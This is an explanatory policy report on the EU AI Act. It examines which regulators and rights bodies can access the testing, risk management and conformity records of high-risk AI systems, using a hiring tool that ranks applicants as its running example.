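# Regulator access to pre-deployment testing documentation for high-risk AI systems

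## High-risk AI systems and the authorities that supervise them

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts its strictest duties on high-risk AI systems. These systems can do serious harm because of how people use them, for example to choose whom to hire, decide who gets credit or welfare, guide a police investigation or help run a medical device. Before selling one, the developer must test it, record the risks found and explain why it considers the system lawful. Regulators, companies and rights organisations disagree about who should be able to read those records, and when.

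To see where the records end up, suppose a software company builds a program that scores job applicants' CVs against a vacancy and gives the recruiter a ranked list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify this kind of tool as high-risk in their practical examples. The Commission reasons that recruiters would rely on the scores as a main basis for their decisions, and that the tool could exclude candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities, or rank them low. The rules for such tools start to apply on 2 December 2027.

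### One tool, from development to sale

The provider of an AI system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. At a company that provides a program for scoring applicants, engineers train the program on old applications and measure, for example, whether it scores disabled applicants lower than others with similar qualifications. The results stay on the company's systems, and no authority receives them automatically.

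To test a high-risk AI system on real applicants, a company needs a real-world testing plan that sets out the trial's aims, methods, participants and safeguards. The company submits the plan for approval to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act. The authority therefore learns of the trial before it starts, but the plan does not contain the trial's results.

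Before the first sale, the company completes the technical documentation, a file that covers the system's design, testing and remaining risks. Article 11 of the Act requires the file to contain enough information for outside assessors and national authorities to judge whether the system complies, but the company keeps the file itself.

The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, this involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has authorised to do these checks, but the provider of a hiring tool does the assessment alone. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reproduces the Act's short procedure for this. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the law and examines the technical documentation to judge whether the tool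 meets the requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its arrangements for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, registers the tool in an EU database without uploading the technical documentation, and can start selling.

An employer that buys a tool to rank job applicants is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The employer receives instructions for use, while the provider keeps the test records. Applicants ranked by the tool don't see the instructions or the test records.

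After a high-risk AI system is sold, market surveillance authorities can obtain the provider's documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to these authorities, so a regulator may first examine a system's documentation because a rejected applicant complained.

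Which regulator supervises a high-risk AI system depends partly on who made its underlying model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives the European Commission's AI regulator, the AI Office, sole charge of many systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. For example, the AI Office would supervise a hiring tool that a large AI company built on its own chatbot model and sold, but a national authority would supervise the same tool if a small firm built it on an unrelated company's model.

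Under the 2026 amendment, a fundamental rights body, meaning a public body that enforces rights such as equality or data protection, requests the documentation from the market surveillance authority, which gets it from the provider where necessary. Rights bodies also keep any power that other laws give them to question companies directly.

The distance matters more because some national regulators may not normally deal with discrimination at work. In April 2026, the European Commission's list of contact points included Italy's cybersecurity agency, Latvia's consumer protection centre and Lithuania's communications regulator, none of which normally does. But a contact point need not be the authority that handles hiring tools.

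### The two classes of high-risk system

The hiring tool is high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A system with one of these uses is high-risk unless its provider can show that an exemption applies.

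That exemption, in Article 6(3), covers systems that pose no significant risk because they only do a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions or prepare the ground for an assessment. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026), an Irish law firm's reading of the draft guidelines, lists as exempt software that sorts CVs into a searchable database without scoring anyone and tools that schedule interviews. A system that profiles people, which includes ranking applicants, can never use the exemption, even if a human reviews its output.

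The provider itself decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must document its reasoning before sale and register the system, and national authorities can ask for the assessment. But the 2026 amendment shortened the public register entry. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of the European Digital Rights network, Amnesty International and other groups, objects that the entry no longer has to include the reasons for the exemption or the countries where the system is on sale. Outsiders can still learn that a provider has exempted itself, but they have less information for deciding whether to challenge the exemption.

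The other class consists of AI in products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, that are covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. An AI system falls into this class only if it is either the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product law also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

The second condition leaves gaps. A product that needs no outside assessment is not high-risk under Annex I, even if AI controls its safety. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) shows this by mapping the procedures in each product law. Its clearest example is custom-made medical software that informs a diagnosis or treatment where a mistake could kill. The software belongs to the highest-risk class of medical device, but because it is not implanted, it escapes outside assessment and therefore the AI Act's high-risk rules.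 Jacobs and colleagues all work at Germany's accreditation body, which vouches for outside assessors, so one might expect them to favour outside assessment, but the gap follows from the wording of the AI Act and the medical device law.

The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, they mostly take effect later, through changes to each product's own law. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B and required the Commission to add matching AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

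### Who reads the file before sale

Only one of the eight Annex III areas involves a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43*, the Act's provision on conformity assessment, sets out the split:

- For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law) or equivalent common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body.
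- For the other seven areas, which include hiring, schooling, credit, welfare and most policing tools, the provider assesses itself and no notified body takes part.

The dispute over access is about that second rule. The file must exist before the hiring tool goes on sale, but usually nobody outside the company reads it unless an authority asks. When sales begin, only the company has judged whether its tests were good enough. If they were not, a regulator has to investigate to find out, and by then employers may have used the tool on many thousands of people.

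Outside review is more common for Annex I products, but not universal. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has applied harmonised standards, and the amended Article 43 keeps that option as long as the standards also cover the AI requirements. Jacobs and colleagues also found that many of the product procedures involve no audit of the manufacturer's quality management system, which is central to the AI Act's own procedures. They finished their article before the amendment became law, and the new text addresses at least part of this criticism by requiring an assessment of that system for Section A products.

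A notified body is also not a regulator. The provider can generally choose its notified body, and Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised the reliance on private bodies under contract to the companies they assess. A public authority reads the file first in one case, when police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment. The market surveillance authority then acts as the notified body.

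The Commission can extend outside review to the other seven areas without new legislation, after considering how well self-assessment protects people and whether notified bodies have the capacity. In the July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council described the role of notified bodies under Annex III as currently limited to biometrics.

A provider must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. The provider of a hiring tool again does this assessment itself. Changes that a learning system makes after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned for them in the original file.

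### The dates, and the systems that escape them

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. The amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, though the bans on certain practices apply regardless. According to the amendment's preamble, a system counts as already on the market once the first unit of its type and model is. If the company lawfully sells one copy of its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to other employers for years without ever completing the file.

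EDRi argues that this rewards providers for putting systems on the market before the deadline, and the wording does create that incentive. Its strength depends on what regulators treat as a significant change, because companies update software all the time. If regulators read the term broadly, most hiring tools would come under the Act within a few versions, but a narrow reading could leave some outside it for a very long time.

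Providers and deployers of existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. A welfare agency's risk-scoring tool in use today therefore has until then, while a new one that reaches the market in 2028 must comply from the start. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives a deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components of the EU's own large databases in areas such as borders and visas.

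In December 2026 the position is this:

| Rule | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain AI practices | Yes, since February 2025; the bans covering child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models | Yes, since August 2025 |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine | Yes, since August 2026 |
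| Powers of market surveillance authorities and the AI Office to demand documents, and rights bodies' access through the authorities | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Rules that classify a system as high-risk | No |
| Duties to manage risks, complete the technical documentation and provide for human oversight | No |

*AI Act update* (2026), a guide from Luxembourg's industry federation, FEDIL, also lists conformity assessment among the postponed duties. The amendment formally postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 43, which covers conformity assessment, is in Section 5. In practice, conformity assessment is postponed too, because providers would assess their systems against the requirements in Section 2.

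Authorities can already demand the hiring tool's technical documentation, but the company does not yet have a duty to have it. The wording of Article 111(2) may also place a tool already on sale outside the Act's document powers altogether, unless its design later changes. Some authorities are still missing, although Member States had to appoint them by August 2025. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that, around the time of the amendment, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified a final contact point, while Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were awaiting final national decisions.

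There is thus about a year left before the first files fall due, and four positions on who should read them:

- Equality and human rights bodies should be able to demand the records straight from the provider.
- Those bodies should go through a single authority, the market surveillance authority, as the 2026 amendment provides.
- Every authority should receive less, with disclosure limited to what it needs for a stated purpose, so that trade secrets and security-sensitive details stay protected.
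- Providers should file the records with a regulator before sale, whether or not anyone has asked for them.

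## What the testing, risk and conformity records contain

The provider of a high-risk AI system writes several kinds of record, some of which would help a regulator much more than others. Most belong to the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* reproduces the Act's list of the minimum contents of this documentation, in nine points that run from the system's intended purpose to the plan for monitoring it after sale. A company that makes a hiring tool, for example, would have to describe the past job applications it trained the tool on, explain what the tool optimises for, and record any trade-offs its engineers made to meet the legal requirements.

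A regulator would use each record for a different purpose:

| Record | What a regulator can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Test logs and reports | Whether the system met targets that the provider had set beforehand |
| Real-world testing plan | Who will take part in a trial, for how long and under what safeguards |
| Risk management records | Which harms the provider foresaw, what it did about them and how much risk it accepted |
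| Quality management documents | Whether the company has proper procedures for building and checking its systems |
| Declaration of conformity | Who takes legal responsibility, and which standards they relied on |
| Post-market monitoring plan | How the provider would notice harm after sale |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | How a particular deployer will use the system, and on whom |

### Test logs and reports

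The European Commission's *Article 9* reproduces the rule that providers must test a high-risk system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined in advance. A metric is the quantity that the provider measures, and a threshold is the result that counts as a pass. The hiring company might decide that its tool may put no more than 5% of well-qualified applicants in the bottom half of the ranking, and that its sample must be large enough to establish this with 95% confidence. Article 9 sets no figures, so the company chooses its own metrics and thresholds, which must suit the system's purpose.

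A company that sets its pass threshold after seeing the test results can always pass. If the tool ranks 8% of well-qualified applicants in the bottom half, the company can set the limit at 10% and truthfully report that the tool passed.

A company can also choose its metric afterwards. AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a non-binding guide to the technical documentation from Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists six possible metrics for discrimination. Three of them have these standard definitions:

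- The parity difference is the gap between two groups in the share of people whom the system selects.
- The equal opportunity difference is the same gap among qualified people only.
- The average odds difference is the mean of two gaps, one among qualified people and one among unqualified people.

Different fairness metrics can give very different impressions of the same tool. Suppose a tool selects qualified women 10 percentage points less often than qualified men, and unqualified women 10 points more often than unqualified men. The average odds difference is zero because the two gaps cancel out. A company that reported only this metric would be giving an accurate figure for a discriminatory tool. Annex IV requires the provider to explain why its metrics suit the system, but a regulator needs the underlying results to judge that explanation.

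Annex IV requires the file to contain the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics used to measure accuracy and potentially discriminatory impacts, and the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. According to AESIA, a test record should contain at least the date, the data version, the system version, the results and a signature.

With those details, a regulator can check whether the version on sale is the one that passed and how many attempts it took. If a faulty tool has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck and engineers test it ten times on fresh samples, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A summary could report that pass and omit the failed runs that a complete log would include.

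AESIA's list, however, omits the threshold and the date on which the provider set it. Elsewhere in the guide, AESIA asks providers to record the acceptable range for each metric and the reasons for choosing it. But to check whether the provider set the range before the test, a regulator would need the file's version history. AESIA recommends using a document system with version control, and a provider that did so could supply that history.

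Test results also depend on which people the data includes. Annex IV requires information on where the data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. AESIA adds that providers should explain why they deleted unusual records and keep a sample of the deleted records. That sample could matter a lot for disabled applicants. For example, the CV of someone who spent six years out of work because of illness may look like an outlier. If engineers removed such CVs from both the training and test data, even a perfect test result would not show a regulator how the tool treats these applicants.

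### The real-world testing plan

Laboratory tests on old applications can't show how recruiters respond to a ranking, so a company may want to try its tool on live vacancies. The trial plan must cover aims, methods, participants, location, duration, monitoring and organisation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*. The trial may last only as long as its objectives require, up to six months, though the provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority first.

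For the hiring tool, the plan would identify the employers taking part, the kinds of applicant the tool will score, and how the company will watch for problems. The Commission has to specify the detailed elements in an implementing act, which will largely determine how useful the plans are. A plan to "evaluate fairness", with no further detail, would commit the company to very little. If the Commission required providers to state their metrics and thresholds, the authority that approves the plan would have a dated copy of them from before the trial. It could later compare them with the test reports in the technical documentation without relying on the company's own version history.

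Participants must normally give informed consent, one of the guarantees that the European Commission's *Recital 141* lists for these trials. The recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would prevent the test, but the trial must then not harm the people involved. Consent may also be weak protection in hiring, because applicants who want the job may not feel free to refuse.

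Article 60 requires the provider to be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. It also adds a duty to protect participants who are vulnerable because of their age or disability, but that duty doesn't mention poverty or migration status. A trial of a welfare or asylum system would mostly involve people who are vulnerable for those reasons, and they would have to rely on the general safeguards.

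A shorter record of the trial goes into the EU database. Under Annex IX of the Act, it includes the provider's and deployers' contact details, a brief description of the system and a summary of the trial plan's main characteristics.

The 2026 amendment extended Article 60 testing beyond Annex III uses to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. It also allowed Member States to permit trials of Section B products, such as cars, under national frameworks. These frameworks must require the provider to agree a testing plan with the authority.

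### Risk management records

Test results show how a system performs, but a regulator also needs to know what the company made of them. Article 9 requires a documented process that continues for as long as the system is in use. For the hiring tool, it would go roughly like this:

1. The company identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It might notice that the tool marks down gaps in employment, which are more common among people who have been ill or have cared for children.
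2. It estimates how serious each risk is, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. A recruiter might read only the top ten CVs, for instance, although the instructions say to review them all.
3. It adopts measures against the risks and tests the tool to find out which measures work best.
4. After sale, it evaluates any further risks that appear in the monitoring data, and goes through the steps again.

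The company must first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible, for example by retraining the tool to ignore employment gaps. It must then add controls for risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the instructions is therefore a poor substitute for a feasible design fix. A regulator can use the records to check whether the company considered such a fix.

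The provider has to record whatever risk remains, called the residual risk, for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 9 requires that this risk be "judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who judges it or by what standard. For a hiring tool the provider decides, since it also carries out the conformity assessment alone. It could compare the expected harm with the cost of preventing it, as engineers often do with mechanical failures. This works less well for discrimination, because a saving for the company doesn't obviously make up for an applicant's loss of equal treatment. The provider's reasons for judging the risk acceptable are therefore among the most valuable parts of the file for an equality body, and probably among the parts that companies would least like to hand over.

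The records only have to cover risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying technical information. If few disabled people apply to an employer because its offices are inaccessible, the provider of the hiring tool can't do much about it, so the provider's file need not discuss the problem.

#### Vulnerable groups in the file

Article 9 requires providers to consider whether their system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups. It doesn't expressly require a separate test or threshold for each group, and the provider initially decides which groups beyond minors are relevant. The hiring company could therefore set one threshold for all applicants combined, and its tool could meet that threshold while performing badly for a small group.

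Annex IV requires the file to give the system's overall accuracy and its accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom the provider intends it to be used. The file must also describe foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of discrimination. So even if a hiring tool passes its overall threshold, a regulator should be able to look up how accurate it was for older or disabled applicants. But Annex IV doesn't list which groups to report. A provider that reported accuracy by sex and age but not disability might argue that it had complied, and the regulator would have to explain why disability was relevant.

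To measure accuracy for disabled people, a provider has to know which people in its data are disabled. The 2026 amendment moved the rules on using such data into a new Article 4a. Providers may use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. They must record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

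The deletion rule protects the people in the data, but it may also mean that nobody can repeat the test on the original data when a regulator opens the file three years later. The signed logs and the results for each group may then be the only remaining records of the test. If the company kept only a statement that it found no significant bias, the regulator would have to trust that statement or arrange a new test.

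#### What a completed entry looks like

AESIA's guide uses two invented systems as examples, one that grants public aid and another that recommends employees for promotion. In the aid example, the provider identifies the risk that the system wrongly refuses a family that qualifies. During design, the provider decides to reduce this risk by accepting that the system will grant aid to slightly more families that don't qualify. It then documents the trade-off under the points that AESIA prescribes: the legal requirements involved, why a compromise was necessary, how the compromise works in functional and technical terms, and how it affects the system's purpose.

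An entry like this would prove that the provider knew of the danger to poor families before selling the system, which matters if the provider later claims the refusals were unforeseeable. But AESIA's sample has no numbers. A regulator would want to know how many eligible families the system still refuses, how many more ineligible families it now accepts, and whether the remaining mistakes fall mainly on certain groups. Wrongly accepting a family can also harm it, since an agency may later demand the money back.

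The promotion example includes an entry on design assumptions, which records that the tool scores written comments about employees by counting positive words such as "good", "correct" and "efficient". Someone who works on discrimination would quickly see that if managers describe equally good men and women in different words, or write shorter reviews for part-time staff, the scores will reflect those habits. The entry doesn't establish that this happens, but an equality body can use it to decide what to test, which it couldn't do with an accuracy figure alone.

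### Conformity records and the missing standards

A provider must also have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for how it develops, tests and monitors its products. BSI, the British standards body, says it covers areas such as risk management, documentation and validation. The procedures apply to the whole company and can't establish that a particular tool is fair. They are most useful to a regulator after something has gone wrong, because the regulator can compare what staff should have done with the test logs. If the company's rules require a senior engineer to approve every failed test and the logs contain no such approval, the regulator has found a weakness that could affect all the company's products.

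The file must list the harmonised standards that the provider applied or, if the provider applied none, describe in detail how it met the requirements. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, so a regulator who disagrees has to rebut that presumption.

As of December 2026, providers of high-risk systems have very few standards to apply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, one harmonised standard is in force and the rest are still in development. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. The revised deadline was August 2025 according to the briefing and August 2026 according to the Council of the EU, and both dates have passed.

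The only finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard to support the AI Act and as part of a broader suite. The standard provides a presumption of conformity only with the requirements it covers. BSI, which offers the British edition, overstates this by saying that it provides a presumption of conformity with the Act. A company could follow EN 18286 fully and still have to prove by other means that its hiring tool meets the rules on risk, data and accuracy.

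The standards that would say more about the tool itself are some way behind:

- The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026.
- The draft on cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, reached the same stage on 7 May 2026 and has a listed publication date of 12 January 2027.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC have allowed AI standards to skip the usual formal vote if the comment round has a positive outcome. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and stresses that the comment round stays open to all national members and stakeholders. But if a standard skips the vote, its drafters address the comments only in the next version. If a disability organisation pointed out a flaw in the risk management standard, companies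 could still earn a presumption of conformity from the flawed text until it was revised. Once the Commission has given a standard legal effect, a regulator has less room to question a company that followed it.

Outsiders also find it hard to follow how the standards are developed. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request to the Commission to make the process more transparent.

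If the main standards are still missing in December 2027, most of the first files will contain each company's own account of how it met the requirements. The files for two hiring tools might then use different metrics, thresholds and ideas of acceptable risk. A regulator would learn more about each company's reasoning from these accounts than from a list of standards, but would need more time and expertise to assess them.

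The declaration of conformity is much shorter than the other records. According to AESIA, it must identify the system and the provider, state that the system complies with the Act and that the provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility, and refer to the standards applied. It also names any notified body involved and gives the place, the date, and the signatory's name and position. It contains no test results. Its value is legal, because a company that has signed it can hardly claim that someone else was responsible for checking the system.

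#### Monitoring and later changes

The post-market monitoring plan is also part of the technical documentation. The provider of a hiring tool may not know whom employers interviewed or rejected after using it, so a good plan would explain how employers will report this back and what result would trigger a new investigation. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for these plans. In the 2026 amendment, Parliament and Council replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to let providers adapt monitoring to their own organisation. Plans from different companies will therefore be harder to compare, and companies will have only three months between the guidance and the start of the rules for Annex III systems.

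The file must also describe relevant changes to the system over its life. In AESIA's promotion example, a bank and an insurer complain that the tool takes too long to analyse their many employees. The provider speeds it up and fills in an update sheet with the date, the new version, the customers' comments, the software changes and the parts of the documentation it has rewritten. AESIA's instructions also call for a comparison of test results before and after every change, but the sample sheet lists no such results. A regulator would have to look elsewhere to find out whether the faster tool still made the same recommendations.

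Providers must keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Start-ups often close before then, and the Act leaves each Member State to decide how the records stay available if a provider goes bankrupt. In AESIA's example, a start-up deposits the login details for its backup with a notary for ten years.

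### The deployer's assessment

The provider describes its system in general, but the harm often depends on who uses it and where. Article 27 of the Act therefore requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys a hiring tool doesn't have to do one, so for most commercial hiring a regulator will have the provider's file but no formal account of how the employer meant to use the tool.

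A city council that bought the same tool would have to describe how it will use the rankings, for how long and how often, and which groups of people they are likely to affect. It would also have to set out the specific risks to those groups, its arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would have to report the results to the market surveillance authority. Because the council doesn't receive the test records, it would depend heavily on the provider's instructions for use. If the provider never measured accuracy for disabled applicants, the council may not find out.

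Many deployers already carry out a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data. Where that assessment meets one of the duties in Article 27, the 2026 amendment lets the deployer copy the relevant parts into the fundamental rights assessment or refer to them. The AI Office must also develop a questionnaire, with an automated tool, to make the fundamental rights assessment easier.

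This saves public bodies from writing the same description twice, and it raises few problems for matters such as the categories of people affected. But an authority that receives an assessment referring to section 4 of another document will need that document too. Staff may also treat the two exercises as one, even though a hiring tool can handle everyone's data securely and lawfully in other respects and still rank older applicants too low. The deployer must still assess that risk, because the amendment allows borrowing only for duties the deployer has already met. A regulator should check whether the borrowed text covers discrimination.

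### Shorter files for smaller companies

Small and medium-sized providers may supply the information required by Annex IV in a simplified way, on a form that the Commission must create. The 2026 amendment extended this option to small mid-caps, which are companies too large to meet the EU's definition of a medium-sized business but with fewer than 750 employees and finances below certain limits. Companies that choose this option must use the form, and notified bodies must accept it.

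Parliament and Council argued that growing companies face similar burdens to small ones and shouldn't suddenly have to meet the rules for large enterprises when they expand. This argument has some merit, because a start-up with fifteen employees may have nobody to write a hundred pages on software architecture, while a large competitor can spread the cost over many products.

A company's size is a poor guide to how much harm its product can do. A small provider can sell a hiring tool to hundreds of employers, and an applicant whom the tool wrongly ranks last suffers the same harm whatever the provider's size. In AESIA's own example, the provider of the promotion tool is a start-up, but its customers include a large bank and a large insurer that use the tool several times a year. A measure based on how many people a system assesses, or on how much depends on the result, would follow the risk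 more closely. It would also be harder to apply, because a provider may not know before the first sale how many people its tool will rank.

Under the amendment, smaller companies still have to supply the elements of Annex IV and meet the same requirements for their systems. AESIA tells small companies that their documentation must cover every aspect in its guide. Providers can scale their quality management procedures to their size but must keep the rigour that compliance requires. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may also simplify certain parts of those procedures, but the amendment didn't extend this option to small mid-caps.

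How much regulators learn from small companies therefore depends largely on what the Commission puts in the form. They would lose little if a company described its hardware in a paragraph or skipped its software diagrams, but a great deal if the form accepted a summary in place of signed test logs, accuracy figures for each group and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

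## When regulators can demand the records

Before a hiring tool goes on sale, an authority sees only its register entry and, if the provider wants to try the tool on real applicants, a testing plan. To read the test logs, the data or the reasons for accepting a risk, the authority must request them, and the conditions are stricter for more sensitive material. The fines in this table are the maximum for a large company, which faces the higher of the two amounts.

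| Power | What triggers it | Main limit | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of a high-risk system | The provider is about to sell it | No test logs or reports | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Registration of a system declared not high-risk | The provider relies on the exemption in Article 6(3) | No reasons for the exemption | A penalty under national law |
| Approval of a testing plan | The provider wants to run a trial on real people | In some countries, 30 days' silence counts as approval | An end to the trial, and a penalty under national law |
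| Notified body review | The system needs outside assessment | The trained model only as a last resort | No certificate, and so no lawful sale |
| Reasoned request | The authority explains why it needs the records | Only what is necessary to demonstrate conformity | €15 million or 3% for not answering, €7.5 million or 1% for a false answer |
| Access to documentation and data sets | The authority needs them for its tasks | Only what is relevant and necessary | Partly a matter of national law |
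| Access to source code | A reasoned request | Only if other checks are exhausted or insufficient | Partly a matter of national law |
| Facts about an underlying general-purpose model | A national investigation can't finish without them | The AI Office decides what is relevant | €15 million or 3% for a model developer that refuses the Commission |

### Registration

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what a provider must enter in the EU database. For a hiring tool, this includes the tool's purpose, a brief description of its inputs and operating logic, the countries where it is on sale, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The instructions are the most informative item because Article 13 of the Act requires them to include the tool's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. This part of the database is public, so an equality body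 or a rejected applicant could read those figures without requesting them, but couldn't check them because the company keeps the test logs.

The entry is much shorter for a system whose provider declares that it is not high-risk. The provider only has to give contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition in Article 6(3) that it relies on, such as a narrow procedural task. Because the 2026 amendment removed the list of countries, a Portuguese regulator can't use the database to find the exempt hiring tools on sale in Portugal. It would have to go through the entries for the whole EU and ask the providers where their tools are sold.

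The regulator can request the provider's assessment without first showing that an exemption looks wrong. Sometimes the registration entry alone will show that it is. For example, a tool whose stated purpose is to rank candidates profiles people, so it can't be exempt. Under Article 80, the authority must order the provider of a wrongly exempted system to comply with the full rules, and a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them faces a fine. The penalty for not registering an exempt system is less certain. Article 99, the Act's main provision on fines, sets a €15 million maximum for failing to meet the ordinary registration duty but doesn't mention the duty to register exempt systems.

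Providers register police, migration and border systems in a secure, non-public section of the database. According to compliance-ai-h.pages.dev's *Article 49*, a copy of the registration rules, these entries leave out the system's operating logic and instructions, the notified body's certificate and the declaration of conformity. A regulator can therefore learn less from the database about a police system than the public can about a hiring tool.

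Public bodies must also register their own use of most Annex III systems. A city council that used the hiring tool would have to add a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment, but a private employer wouldn't have to register.

### Trials on real people

A provider needs approval for its testing plan in each country where it wants to run the trial. If an authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan and the trial as approved, but only where national law provides for tacit approval, according to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Elsewhere, the provider has to wait for an authorisation.

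Tacit approval protects companies from an authority that never replies, but it also means a trial on job applicants could begin without any official having read the plan. This is most likely where the regulator is short of staff. According to *Article 76* on compliance-ai-h.pages.dev, an authority that objects must give its reasons and explain how the provider can challenge them.

The authority can still suspend or end the trial after it has begun, or require the company to change any aspect of it. If it does, it must share its reasons with regulators in other countries where the trial took place. Article 60 also requires Member States to let their authorities demand information from the company and inspect the trial unannounced.

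When a trial ends, the company must notify the authority of the "final outcomes". The authority can therefore get performance figures before the first sale, which it wouldn't normally get for a tool tested only on old applications. But "final outcomes" is vague, and a company might send a one-page summary unless the authority asks for more. Outsiders learn even less, because only market surveillance authorities and the Commission can see a trial's register entry unless the provider agrees to publish it.

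### Notified bodies

Notified bodies have the clearest right to look inside a system before sale. Suppose a company wants to sell software that identifies people on stadium cameras, and it hasn't fully applied harmonised standards. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It reads the technical documentation and assesses the company's quality management system.
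2. It examines the training, validation and testing data as far as its task requires, by remote access where appropriate.
3. It asks for further evidence or tests, and runs its own tests if the company's are unsatisfactory.
4. If all other reasonable means have failed to establish whether the software complies, it makes a reasoned request for the trained model and its parameters.

The parameters are the numbers, set during training, that the model uses to compare faces. A competitor with a copy could run the model without paying to develop it, which is presumably why access to the parameters comes last and remains subject to trade secret and intellectual property law.

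A notified body can refuse the certificate that a company needs to sell its system, but it can't fine anyone. It must give detailed reasons for a refusal. If the fault lies in the training data, the company has to retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the notified body carries out periodic audits and may retest the system during them. The company must also let it enter the premises where engineers design and test the software.

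Companies usually choose their own notified body. But for biometric systems under the AI Office's supervision, the European Commission's *Article 75* makes the Commission responsible for the assessment. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body that acts on its behalf, though the company still pays. This should weaken the body's incentive to be lenient in the hope of repeat business.

### Investigating a hiring tool

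No notified body examines a hiring tool, so a regulator starts with much less information. Suppose several rejected applicants complain in 2028 that a tool built by a small software company marks down people who have been off work with a long illness. A national market surveillance authority takes the case. If the tool scored loan applicants for a bank, the country's financial supervisor would normally take it instead. The market surveillance authority first looks at the register, where the instructions for use state a low error rate but give no figure for disabled applicants.

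The authority then sends the company a reasoned request under Article 21. The company must supply the information and documentation needed to show that the tool meets the requirements, in a language the authority can easily understand. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, the company must also give the authority access to the tool's automatic logs, if it controls them. The logs are valuable because they record what the tool did with real applicants. If the employer runs the tool on its own servers, the authority will probably have to get the logs from the employer.

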